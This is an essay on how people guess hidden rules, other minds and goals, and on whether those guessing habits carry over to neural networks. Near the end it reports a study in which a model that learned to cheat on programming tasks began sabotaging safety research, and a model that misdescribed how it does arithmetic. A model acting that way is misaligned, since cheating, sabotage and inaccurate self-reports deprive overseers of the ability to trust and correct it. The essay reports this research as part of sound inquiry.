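People who looked for Kepler's third law in unlabeled numbers had to think of a hypothesis, but they had all their data from the start. Inquirers usually also have to decide what to test. The psychologist Peter Wason (1960) studied both steps in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule when they felt sure of it.

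The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right the first time they announced a rule. Many of the others thought of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and were told each time that the set fitted. They became more confident, although the true rule would have produced the same replies.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that the students' method was reasonable. The students tested cases that should fit the rule if their hypothesis was correct, which Klayman and Ha call a positive test strategy. Whether it works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

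If the numbers run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible sets of three, counting different orders and repeated numbers. Six of them go up by two, and 120 are in increasing order, which is Wason's rule. A student who believes the rule is "up by two" and tests only those six will hear "yes" every time and never find the mistake. If he instead picks sets at random from the other 994, each test has about an 11% chance of exposing the error, because 114 of them fit Wason's rule.

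Now suppose the true rule is "even numbers that go up by two". Three of the student's six sets, such as 3, 5, 7, no longer fit, so each positive test has a 50% chance of exposing the error. Testing sets outside the six would never expose it, because every set that fits the true rule also goes up by two. Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests are often the better choice, because what people are trying to explain is usually rare.

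Wason's example added to the difficulty because the numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest a pattern that was not part of his rule, so most first guesses were too narrow. His students' failures show what can happen when the natural guess is misleading, but not how often it misleads people outside the laboratory. They also show that testing a guess is not enough to correct it if the guess determines which tests a person thinks of.

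### A game that stopped making sense

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured what happens when a whole set of natural guesses fails. Their study, *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, is the closest laboratory model of a guessing instinct in an unfamiliar world. They built a simple game in which the player moves a small robot up ladders and along platforms, past flames and an angry-looking creature, to reach a princess. They did not tell players the goal or which figure they controlled.

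Most people can guess nearly all of this from the picture. Forty players needed just under a minute and about 3,000 key presses on average. Another forty played a version with the same layout and rules, but with graphics that no longer showed what anything was or what it was for. They needed about two minutes and more than 6,000 key presses.

For comparison, the researchers tried a learning program that explores whatever it cannot yet predict. It needed about four million actions in either version. The new graphics made no real difference because the program started with no knowledge of ladders or princesses.

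In a larger version of the game, which people normally finished in about two minutes, the researchers changed one kind of clue at a time:

- They replaced the pictures of objects with plain blocks, so players could see that something was there but not what it was.
- They gave objects misleading pictures, so that dangerous things looked attractive and useful things looked dangerous.
- They filled the empty space with blocks too, so players could not see which parts of the screen were objects.
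- They disguised the platforms and ladders, so players could not see where the robot could stand or climb.
- They gave things that behaved alike different appearances, so learning about one ladder no longer helped a player recognise the next.
- They changed how ladders worked, so players had to discover an unusual way of climbing them.

All of these changes slowed people down. Plain blocks more than doubled the time, because players had to find out what each thing did. Misleading pictures slowed players further, because they first had to give up a wrong idea about each thing. In that case, the players' guessing habits fit the game so badly that they were worse than having none.

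The most general expectations mattered most. Players did worse when they could not tell objects from background, or when similar things looked different, than when they could not tell what the objects were. When the researchers removed many of these clues at once, the average time rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

If time were proportional to the number of guesses, a tenfold increase in time would mean that the clues had supplied about 3.3 bits of guidance. This figure is rough, because players spend some of the time moving the robot, and they learn from their mistakes. The comparison with the program is even rougher, because the program took over a thousand times as many actions as people did but also had to learn to see and to control the robot.

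The experiment cannot show that any of these expectations are inborn. People learn that a game ends when the hero reaches a princess, and most players had presumably seen games before. The expectation that the world contains separate objects is more likely to be inborn, since even young infants seem to have it. Peirce used "instinct" for both inborn and learned habits, and either kind would slow a player down in a game where it did not hold.

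The altered game was also more familiar than it looked. The robot still moved when the player pressed a key, a fall or a collision still had immediate consequences, and the goal was still a place to reach. Because people could try things hundreds of times in a few minutes and see what happened, they eventually recovered from their bad guesses. An investigator who can run only a few tests, or who learns the results late, would have more trouble.

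### Puzzles that people made

People do very well on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of rule-finding puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move every shape down until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, colouring every square correctly.

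In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on 800 of these puzzles, allowing three attempts at each. On average, people solved about 76% of the puzzles in the easier half and 64% in the harder half. Even a three-by-three grid can be coloured in a billion ways with ten colours. Someone who solves 64% of such puzzles in three attempts does about 200 million times better than random colouring, which is roughly 28 bits of guidance. This is close to the 33 bits in Peirce's argument from Galileo.

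But the examples in each puzzle supply much of that guidance, and the way Chollet made the puzzles supplies more. He built them from ideas that psychologists believe people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and purposeful movement, so he and the solvers favoured the same kinds of rule. *ARC-AGI-2*, a harder set that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. High human scores on such puzzles show that people can quickly find rules that other people consider natural, but they are little evidence of how well people find rules that come from anywhere else.

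In *H-ARC*, about ten people attempted each of the 800 puzzles, and ten puzzles went unsolved, even though a person had made them up. If every puzzle in the harder half had been equally difficult, with a 64% success rate, the chance of ten people all failing a given one would be about 1 in 27,000. So the failures were concentrated in certain puzzles, and people tended to miss the same rules. Some of them may have found the rule and then coloured a square wrongly. But where nobody thought of the rule, asking several more people like them would probably not have helped much.

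## Evidence from guesses about people and animals

People find a hidden rule more easily when another person made it up, and the same similarity between minds should help them guess what others are thinking or trying to do. Peirce thought people were remarkably good at this. His main evidence is the story of how he caught a thief, which takes up about half of *Guessing*.

### The stolen watch

Dauben, Richmond and Schmidt, in *Peirce on Abduction and Diagrams in Mathematical Reasoning*, date the theft to 21 June 1879. Peirce had come to New York on the overnight boat from Fall River, carrying a $350 watch that belonged to the Coast Survey. He woke with a foggy head, hurried to a conference, and realized when he arrived that he had left the watch, its chain and his overcoat in his cabin. When he got back to the boat, they were gone.

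Peirce had the boat's Black waiters, about twenty men, stand in a row. He chatted with each about something unexpected, hoping to seem so foolish that the thief would give himself away. When he noticed nothing, he told himself that he had to name somebody anyway, and walked in a small loop that took less than a minute. By the time he turned back, "all shadow of doubt had vanished". He took one man aside, offered him fifty dollars to return the stolen things and threatened him with prison, but the man said he knew nothing.

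Peirce told the head of the Pinkerton detective agency's New York branch that he had no reason for his suspicion but was entirely confident of it. The agency's detective instead suspected another waiter, who was a known criminal. He reasoned that Peirce's man had been the captain's valet for years and could not have been on the deck where the cabin was. The detective had the other waiter followed, but the waiter pawned nothing. The agency then offered pawnbrokers a reward of $150, and one came forward with the watch. His description convinced Peirce that the customer was the valet. Peirce found the chain at the bottom of a trunk in the valet's flat and the overcoat in a bundle on the piano in the flat across the landing.

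If this is accurate, Peirce was right and the professional, who had better reasons, was wrong. The agency's postcard to pawnbrokers survives, so the theft is well documented. The evidence for the guess, however, is Peirce's own account, written some 28 years later. He promised he had exaggerated nothing, but his example of the half-hidden fresco shows how easily a memory like this can change.

Picking the right man out of twenty every time would take log₂20, or about 4.3, bits of guidance. A single success cannot show that Peirce could do this every time, or even often, since a blind guess has a one in twenty chance of being right. He says he could tell "many other true tales of successful guessings", but he mentions no unsuccessful ones. Someone who made twenty blind guesses of this kind over a lifetime would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

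Peirce had also narrowed the field before guessing. If 320 people on board could have taken the watch, reducing them to twenty provides four bits of information, almost as much as picking the thief from the twenty. He chose the twenty by race and occupation, and does not say whether the boat had any white waiters or why he lined up nobody else. Later accounts tend to leave this out. Dauben and colleagues write that he had the captain line up "all hands", and Turrisi mentions only waiters.

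Lele (2012), in *Semiotic Ideologies of Race*, uses Peirce's logic to explain what goes wrong in racial profiling. A police officer guesses that a driver who resembles some known drug traffickers in skin colour may resemble them in other ways, and then treats the guess as an established rule. On the New Jersey Turnpike in the 1990s, Black people made up 13.5% of drivers and 15% of speeders, but 35% of the drivers police pulled over. Officers who stop more Black drivers will arrest more of them, and the arrests then seem to justify the stops. Lele does not discuss the watch, but Peirce's success in identifying the thief has a similar defect. Peirce lined up only Black waiters, so if the thief had been anyone else on board, Peirce might have accused an innocent man with the same confidence.

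Peirce's confidence certainly misled him about people at other times. According to *Peirce's Prejudices against Hispanics and the Ethical Scope of His Philosophy* (Campos, 2014), he blamed the Spanish without proof for blowing up the American battleship *Maine* in 1898, and thought this justified going to war. Peirce knew of the danger in general. He wrote in *Guessing* that one would always trust the instinct if one could be sure of telling its promptings from "the self-flatteries of personal desire", but he did not explain how to do so.

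Peirce explained his success with the watch the same way he explained the pressure experiments. He had picked up signs without noticing them, and the answer came once he stopped straining for it. Turrisi develops this idea by comparing a good guesser to a good listener, who sets his own ambition aside and attends to the other person. But in the pressure experiments there was always a real difference for the finger to detect, whereas a guilty waiter chatting about something else may have shown no sign of his guilt.

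### How well people judge strangers

In an 1895 passage that Paavola quotes, Peirce described a stranger who seems dishonest "owing to indications too slight for me to know what they are". He thought such an impression might be well founded, and psychologists have since tested impressions like it many times.

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from experiments in which people rated someone's behaviour after seeing or hearing less than five minutes of it. The experiments tested how well these ratings predicted an outcome, such as a supervisor's rating of a therapist's work or students' ratings of a teacher. The average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This corresponds to answering a yes/no question correctly about 70% of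 the time, when each answer is true half the time. Observers who had less than half a minute did about as well as those who had four or five minutes.

The results for lies look much worse. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the judgments of more than 24,000 people in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). In most of the experiments, about half the statements were lies, and the judges had no special equipment or background information. They were right 54% of the time, which is about 0.1 bits of guidance. They correctly judged 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what people told them.

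These figures would have been little use to Peirce. Suppose all twenty waiters had denied taking the watch. With average skill, he would have had a 47% chance of judging the thief a liar and a 39% chance of misjudging each innocent man as one. On average, seven of the nineteen innocent men would have seemed to be lying. A man who seemed to be lying would have had a 6% chance of being the thief, up from 5% before he spoke.

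Much of the gap between 70% and 54% comes from the way the researchers measured accuracy. Bond and DePaulo counted the judgments of individuals, whereas Ambady and Rosenthal defined accuracy for the combined judgment of a group. Combining judgments cancels out many individual errors. Suppose each observer's ratings correlate only 0.15 with the truth, and any two observers' ratings correlate 0.1 with each other. The average rating of n observers then has a correlation with the truth of

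0.15 × √(n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)))

The figure for twenty observers is 0.39. So a group can predict fairly well even if its members are poor judges, but Peirce guessed alone. Ambady and Rosenthal's review included experiments on lying, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between judgments in these experiments and in the rest.

How well people guess may also depend on what they are guessing. A teacher who seems warm in a silent clip probably also seems warm to students, whose ratings depend partly on that impression. Observers may therefore be reacting to the same manner as the students, without having to discover anything hidden. Liars, by contrast, try to control how they come across.

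Later research suggests that lies are hard to detect mainly because there are few clues. Maria Hartwig and Bond concluded in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) that people mostly rely on the right signs, but that these signs are only weakly related to lying. Bond and DePaulo found in 2008 that judges differ in accuracy hardly more than chance would produce, so there is little evidence that a few people have a special gift. When DePaulo and other colleagues combined earlier studies in 1997, they found an average correlation of only 0.04 between a judge's confidence and accuracy. Peirce's certainty on his short walk is therefore almost no evidence that he was right.

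One experiment came close to testing Peirce's own explanation. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014), Leanne ten Brinke, Dayna Stimson and Dana Carney showed people videos of suspects in a staged theft, some of whom had taken the money. When asked directly, the viewers could not tell who was lying. But in tests of reaction time, they linked liars' faces with words such as "dishonest" slightly more readily than they did truth-tellers' faces. Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed the data in 2015 and found that these reactions were no better than the direct answers for sorting liars from truth-tellers. A tiny average difference across many viewers can be statistically significant without helping anyone judge a particular suspect.

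Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch liars by their manner. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most said they had learned of it later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Peirce also recovered his watch through information from someone else. The pawnbroker came forward because of the reward, and would have done so whomever Peirce suspected.

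### Working back from movement to a goal

People do much better when they can see what someone is doing. A person who watches a neighbour walk past the shops to the bus stop, look at the timetable and wait there will rarely misjudge what the neighbour wants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a mathematical account of these judgments. In their account, an observer assumes that the other person has a goal and chooses roughly the most efficient actions for achieving it, and then reasons backwards from the actions to the goal.

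The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the person act. The term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the person did. Efficient actions are the most likely, but the model allows for mistakes and detours.

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, sixteen people watched a small circle move across a grid with a wall in the middle. The letters A and B marked the upper and lower right-hand corners, and C marked a third place that varied. The researchers told the participants that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters and that it could not pass through walls. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each letter was to be the goal. There were 99 such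 displays.

In one display the wall was solid, and the circle went up and around it. Until the circle got past the wall, people rated A and B about equally likely, because its route was close to the shortest one to either. Then the circle took a step towards B, and people quickly settled on B. Another display showed the same path, but with a gap in the wall. People thought B much less likely while the circle was going around this wall, because a circle heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap.

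A simplified version shows how the gap changes the result. Suppose that A and B are the only possible goals and seem equally likely at first, and that the circle chooses a route with a probability proportional to e raised to minus the route's length. The routes have these lengths:

| Goal | Through the gap | Around the wall | Chance of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 12 | 73% |
| B | 10 | 13 | 5% |

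If the circle goes around, the probability that it is heading for A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 94%. If the wall is solid, a circle with either goal must go around, so the probability stays at 50%. How much the movement reveals about the circle's goal therefore depends on what else the circle could have done.

But in the display with the gap, the circle took the long way to B. Because an inefficient route to one goal can look just like an efficient route to another, the assumption of efficiency misled people until they saw the circle turn.

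The researchers also had to decide what kinds of goals an observer would consider. They give the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be heading for one place erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and set off on the next. Baker and colleagues built a version of the model for each possibility. The version that let goals change matched people's average ratings best in this experiment, and it followed them closely as the circle moved. The match is a little less impressive because the researchers had adjusted two numbers in the model to fit the ratings, one for how reliably the circle takes the best route and one for how often it changes its goal.

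The match shows how people reason about goals but not how often they are right, since the circle had no goal except the one the researchers gave it. The participants also chose from three given letters and did not have to think of possible goals themselves, so even perfect judgment could provide at most 1.6 bits of guidance. Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among goals the observer is already considering, while Peirce's instinct would have to supply the right goal in the first place.

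The assumption that others act efficiently appears very early in life. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old watched a simple shape take an efficient route to a goal. When the surroundings changed, the infants expected the shape to take whichever route was now most efficient. This is better evidence for an inborn readiness than anything in the research on moving balls. But a six-month-old has already watched people reach for things many times, and Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the origins of the ability as an open question.

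### Goals where there are none

Adults, like the infants in these experiments, attribute goals to flat shapes on a screen. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a box with a flap that opens like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, often with one bullying the others. According to Baker and colleagues, later researchers found that people see such films this way even when told not to.

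The students were partly right, because Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes by hand to give this impression. The viewers had recovered something of what the two men had in mind. That defence does not apply to a later experiment. *The Wolfpack Effect*, by Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl (2010), showed people arrowhead shapes that moved at random but always turned to point at a disc. The shapes seemed to be hunting the disc as a pack. They were no more likely to reach it than shapes that pointed elsewhere, so their behaviour did not tend towards the outcome that people saw in it.

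People thus readily guess at goals from clues that normally indicate a goal in animals, such as which way something is facing. This habit saves time with creatures that have goals, because people only have to work out which goal. But it doesn't help them notice when something has no goal, or has one that a different clue would reveal.

### The horse that seemed to calculate

The best-known wrong guess about an animal's mind concerns a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, the retired Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic, and Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof the right number of times. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined him and found no trickery and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Hans answered even when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the question.

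Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse more systematically and published the results in 1907. His controls went roughly as follows:

1. He compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew, for example by holding up a number card without looking at it. Hans was nearly always right in the first case and right less than one time in ten in the second.
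2. He put large blinkers on Hans. When the horse could not see the questioner, he almost never got the answer right.
3. He watched the questioners. They leaned forward very slightly after asking, which started Hans tapping, and raised their heads very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him.
4. He made these movements deliberately, and found that he could start and stop the tapping without asking any question.
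5. He took the horse's place in the laboratory. Visitors thought of a number, and Pfungst tapped until he saw the tiny movement of the head. It worked with most of them, although they had no idea that they were moving.

Hans did something close to what Peirce claimed to have done on the boat, since he responded correctly to signs that people did not know they were giving. The people around him guessed less well, supposing that he was counting, as a person would, because his taps stopped at the right number. They watched him for years without discovering their mistake, because von Osten always knew the answers to the questions he asked. Nobody showed that the arithmetic explanation was wrong until somebody varied whether the questioner knew the answer.

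Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, had already proposed a safeguard against such errors in 1894. Under his rule, known as Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would be enough. One of his examples was his terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony first lift the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then take weeks to learn to do it smoothly. A visitor who saw only the finished action might have thought that Tony understood latches, since it would have looked the same either way. Morgan could decide between the explanations because he knew how Tony had learned.

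The canon would have made people suspicious of a horse that did arithmetic, but it would not have led anyone to think of tiny head movements. Morgan did not mean the canon as a ban. He later added that researchers may appeal to a higher ability if they have independent evidence that the animal has it.

Refusing human-like explanations of animal behaviour can also cause mistakes. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls this refusal "anthropodenial". He argues that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is often that similar mental processes cause the behaviour. It may then be simpler to call a chimpanzee angry than to invent a separate cause for behaviour that anger would explain in a human.

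The psychologist Donald Hebb reported a practical test of this in *Emotion in Man and Animal* (1946). Researchers at a chimpanzee laboratory tried for two years to describe the animals' temperaments without any human-like terms. They produced an almost endless list of separate acts and could find no order in it. When the staff used ordinary words such as "friendly", "shy" or "hates strangers", they could describe each animal briefly, and a newcomer could use the description to handle it safely. The ordinary words helped people predict behaviour that the list had not. However, the staff knew these animals well, and chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives.

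If Peirce was right that people became good at reading minds by living among other people, they should read other apes better than more distantly related animals. Kirsty Graham and Catherine Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a Great Ape Dictionary*, showed more than 5,000 people short videos of common chimpanzee and bonobo gestures. Viewers chose each gesture's meaning from four options, such as "groom me" or "give me that food". They were right slightly more than half the time, compared with a quarter for blind guessing, which is about one bit of guidance. The correct answers came from fieldwork that recorded which response made an ape stop gesturing. This standard depends on what the gesture tends to bring about, so it doesn't require knowing how the ape felt.

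Cats seem harder to read. Lauren Dawson and colleagues (2019) showed clips of cats' faces to more than 6,000 people and asked whether each cat was in a pleasant or an unpleasant situation. The average score was just under 12 out of 20, or about a quarter of a bit. About 13% of participants, whom some newspapers called "cat whisperers", scored 15 or more, but about 11% would do so by luck if everyone had the same 59% chance of being right on each clip. The two experiments used different questions and kinds of behaviour, so they only weakly support the idea that likeness to humans explains the difference.

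People who think they are reading an animal's mood from its behavior may be inferring it from the situation. In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2025), Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne filmed a dog in pleasant situations, such as seeing his lead, and unpleasant ones, such as meeting a vacuum cleaner. They edited some videos so that he seemed to be reacting to a different situation. Viewers judged his mood largely by the situation they saw, and the same footage of him looked happier to them when he appeared to be looking at something nice.

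## Arguments for and against transfer to neural networks

People misread the dog's mood even though humans and dogs are both mammals and have lived together for thousands of years. The case against transfer starts from the fact that a neural network has no such kinship with us and fits neither of Peirce's two fields. Those who expect transfer reply that a network can come to resemble us in other ways. It may have learned from human writing, and it may have found the same categories in the world or the same simple solutions as we have.

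### The range of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in June 2008 that asking what "AIs" will be like is a trick question. Humans form a natural group because they all have the same kind of brain. "AI" covers every other kind of mind that could exist, and Yudkowsky compared it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, points to a 1984 paper in which the philosopher Aaron Sloman had already described the task of mapping possible minds.

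We know a lot about a human stranger before seeing him do anything. *Mind design space*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, notes that he almost certainly feels anger and happiness, can see and hear, and speaks a language. People rarely notice these assumptions because they nearly always hold among humans. Yudkowsky gives the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. The artist treated his own attraction as a fact about the woman, so he gave it to the monster too.

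Yudkowsky also argues that a trillion bits could describe about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so any claim about what all minds do has at least that many chances to be false.

The huge number of possible minds is a good reason to distrust claims about all of them, but a much weaker reason to distrust claims about the ones that engineers build. There are also astronomically many possible books, yet anyone can guess a lot about the next novel to appear in English, because authors don't choose words at random. Training doesn't produce minds at random either. The argument is therefore strongest for networks whose training contained nothing human. For other networks, it doesn't settle how far training narrows the range of possible minds, or whether it narrows it toward minds like ours.

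### What biologists expected of beetles

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a more specific way to guess wrong. People predicting how a process will solve a problem usually look for a solution themselves. Their own preferences guide the search, so the first solution they think of tends to be one they find acceptable. They then expect the process to reach the same solution, though the process has no such preferences.

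In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own numbers to avoid exhausting their food. According to Sterelny's *Return of the group*, Wynne-Edwards thought this was the central function of territories in birds, and that dominance hierarchies and communal breeding served the same purpose. He explained this by group selection, in which groups that bred without restraint ruined their food supply and died out, while groups that held back survived.

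Within any group, an animal that holds back leaves fewer young than a neighbour that doesn't, so restraint will disappear unless selection between groups is strong enough to make up for this. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, counts Wynne-Edwards's account of population size among the "dismal failures" of group-selection explanations, although he has run successful group-selection experiments.

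In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Michael Wade produced strong selection between groups of flour beetles. Every 37 days he selected among populations, for large numbers of adults in one treatment and for small numbers in another. The selected populations responded within three or four generations. In a third series he did not select between populations, so only individuals competed, and numbers also fell, from more than 200 adults to about 50.

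Yudkowsky writes that when Wade selected beetle populations for small numbers, the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than breeding with restraint. Wade's paper supports only part of this. Some of the low-number populations had more cannibalism than the controls, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. On average, adults in the low-number populations ate eggs and larvae less often than control adults did, and the paper does not report a preference for females.

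Laying fewer eggs is close to the restraint that the biologists had expected. They had treated restraint as the only way to produce a small population, but there were several. A commenter on the post objected that humans facing scarcity have enslaved their neighbours and killed children, so a person could easily have thought of something as grim. Yudkowsky replied that the idea "did not in fact occur to the group selectionists". He may be right, though entomologists had known for decades that flour beetles eat their own eggs. A specialist on the species would have had a better chance of guessing the outcome than someone reasoning about animals in general.

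Pessimistic guesses are no safer than optimistic ones. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by a defender of group selection, describes William Muir's work breeding hens. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because these hens had done well by attacking their neighbours. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, egg production rose 160% in six generations and the birds were peaceful. A pessimist who expected the second method to produce cruelty would have been wrong.

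Biologists had also tried a rule of caution similar to Morgan's canon. George Williams proposed in 1966 that they assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly ruled it out, which in practice meant explaining traits without group selection. But every laboratory experiment that Goodnight lists found a response to group selection, and the response was always greater than expected from the classical models.

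Like Wade's and Muir's procedures, training keeps whatever raises the score. To predict the result, someone has to work out which changes are possible and how each would affect the score. Whether people would approve of a result is not evidence about whether training will produce it. This argument applies to every network trained on a score, but it matters most when the network can score well in many ways that its trainers have not considered.

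### Separating a goal from the way a system pursues it

Another argument concerns how much an observer can learn from a person's behaviour, even after seeing all of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching what they do. They describe the person with two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's mistakes and biases.

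The hospital cart can serve as a small example. Suppose it comes to a junction with the pharmacy on the left and the laundry on the right, and always turns left. Each of these descriptions fits:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy 1, laundry 0 | Choose the highest number |
| Pharmacy −1, laundry 0 | Choose the lowest number |
| Everything 0 | Turn left, whatever the numbers are |
| Pharmacy 0, laundry 1 | Turn left, whatever the numbers are |

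In the last row, the cart's assumed goal is to reach the laundry, and it is very bad at getting there. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

Moving the blue floor can show whether a cart is heading for the floor or for the pharmacy. But if we reverse both the numbers and the way the cart chooses between them, it does the same thing in every hospital, so more trials would not help us tell the two versions apart.

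The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't help either:

1. Anyone who has a reward function and a planner can easily compute the behaviour from them. So no description can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself.
2. The third row of the table is little more than that program with a zero attached, so it is among the shortest descriptions.
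3. Reversing the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the reversed description is about as short as the original.
4. A description that people would find reasonable must also specify the person's biases. It has to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That takes extra information, so it is probably longer than the absurd descriptions.

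The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mainly with informal arguments. The third step depends on what "about as short" means. If each extra bit halves a description's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely, so a small difference in length could matter. The cart's programs don't differ in length, since one that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest.

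People often agree about what someone wants and when he is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. If a man searches his pockets at his front door and then swears, everyone assumes that he wanted his keys and forgot them, not that he wanted to be locked out. The agreement is incomplete even among humans, since a 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. We cannot take any of these assumptions for granted with a network.

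The theorem does less damage if a network's goal is simply the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about. All four rows of the table agree on that outcome, so if investigators knew what the cart would do everywhere, they would have nothing left to settle. The problem returns when the network changes. Suppose the cart goes to the pharmacy in 80% of trials and to the laundry in the rest, and that it chooses the pharmacy with probability

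1 / (1 + e^(−βr))

Here r is how much higher the pharmacy scores than the laundry, and β is how reliably the cart chooses the higher score. From the 80% we can infer only that βr is about 1.39. One cart could have r = 1 and β = 1.39, and another r = −1 and β = −1.39. Suppose further training adds 1.39 to β in both. The first cart will then go to the pharmacy 94% of the time and the second 50%, although their choices were indistinguishable before the training.

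Engineers know how the network was produced, which gives them one advantage over people who study people. Since training favoured high scores, they can reasonably assume that the network is competent at something that led to those scores. However, this assumption doesn't rule out the 1,023 goals that would have scored equally well. An assumption about the planner also has to be very accurate. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that even a slightly wrong one can lead to a badly wrong reward function.

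### Characters learned from human writing

The best argument for transfer applies to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They are first trained to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. What a frightened patient writes next depends on what the patient believes and wants, so a network that keeps track of those beliefs and wants will predict better. It learns to continue a text in the voice of many different characters, and further training turns it into a helpful assistant. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing a role.

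Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of the AI company Anthropic developed this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that the later training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the network has already learned. If so, people can predict a chatbot's behaviour much as they routinely predict each other's, by asking what sort of character would have behaved as it did in training and what else that character would do.

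Marks and colleagues use the idea that training selects a character to explain a 2025 result from Anthropic. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. This makes little sense if the model learned only a programming trick. It makes more sense if training selected a character, because someone who cheats against the rules is probably dishonest in other ways, while someone who cheats on request need not be. But Marks and colleagues gave this explanation after the result was known, so it doesn't show that people would have predicted the result.

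Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that a model can shift from one character to another. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a pattern of activity in one of their models corresponded to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it restored normal behaviour. In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues compared 275 roles in three openly available models. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual assistant, and some conversations, such as emotional ones, pushed the models away from the assistant role. An observer who understands the assistant very well may therefore still guess wrong if a different character has taken its place.

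If the persona account is right, it also reduces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. A character that comes from human writing will tend to have human aims and make human mistakes, so the assumptions people share about one another should be roughly true of it.

But a model can have a human-like character without human-like processes. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Anyone who believed this description would have been wrong about how the model adds. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and whether it will explain as much when companies do more training by reward.

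### Do networks find the world's own categories?

Another argument for transfer applies even to networks that don't learn from human writing. If the world is divided into certain kinds of thing, any system that learns enough about it may end up with the same divisions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument, that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures or text.

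"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares how vision networks and language models represent about a thousand pictures and their captions. For each picture, it finds the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly, does the same for the captions with a language model, and counts how many of the ten appear in both lists. Better language models agreed more with the vision network, but the highest agreement was only about 16%. Chance would give about 1%, so the two kinds of network have something in common, though they disagree about most of each picture's closest neighbours.

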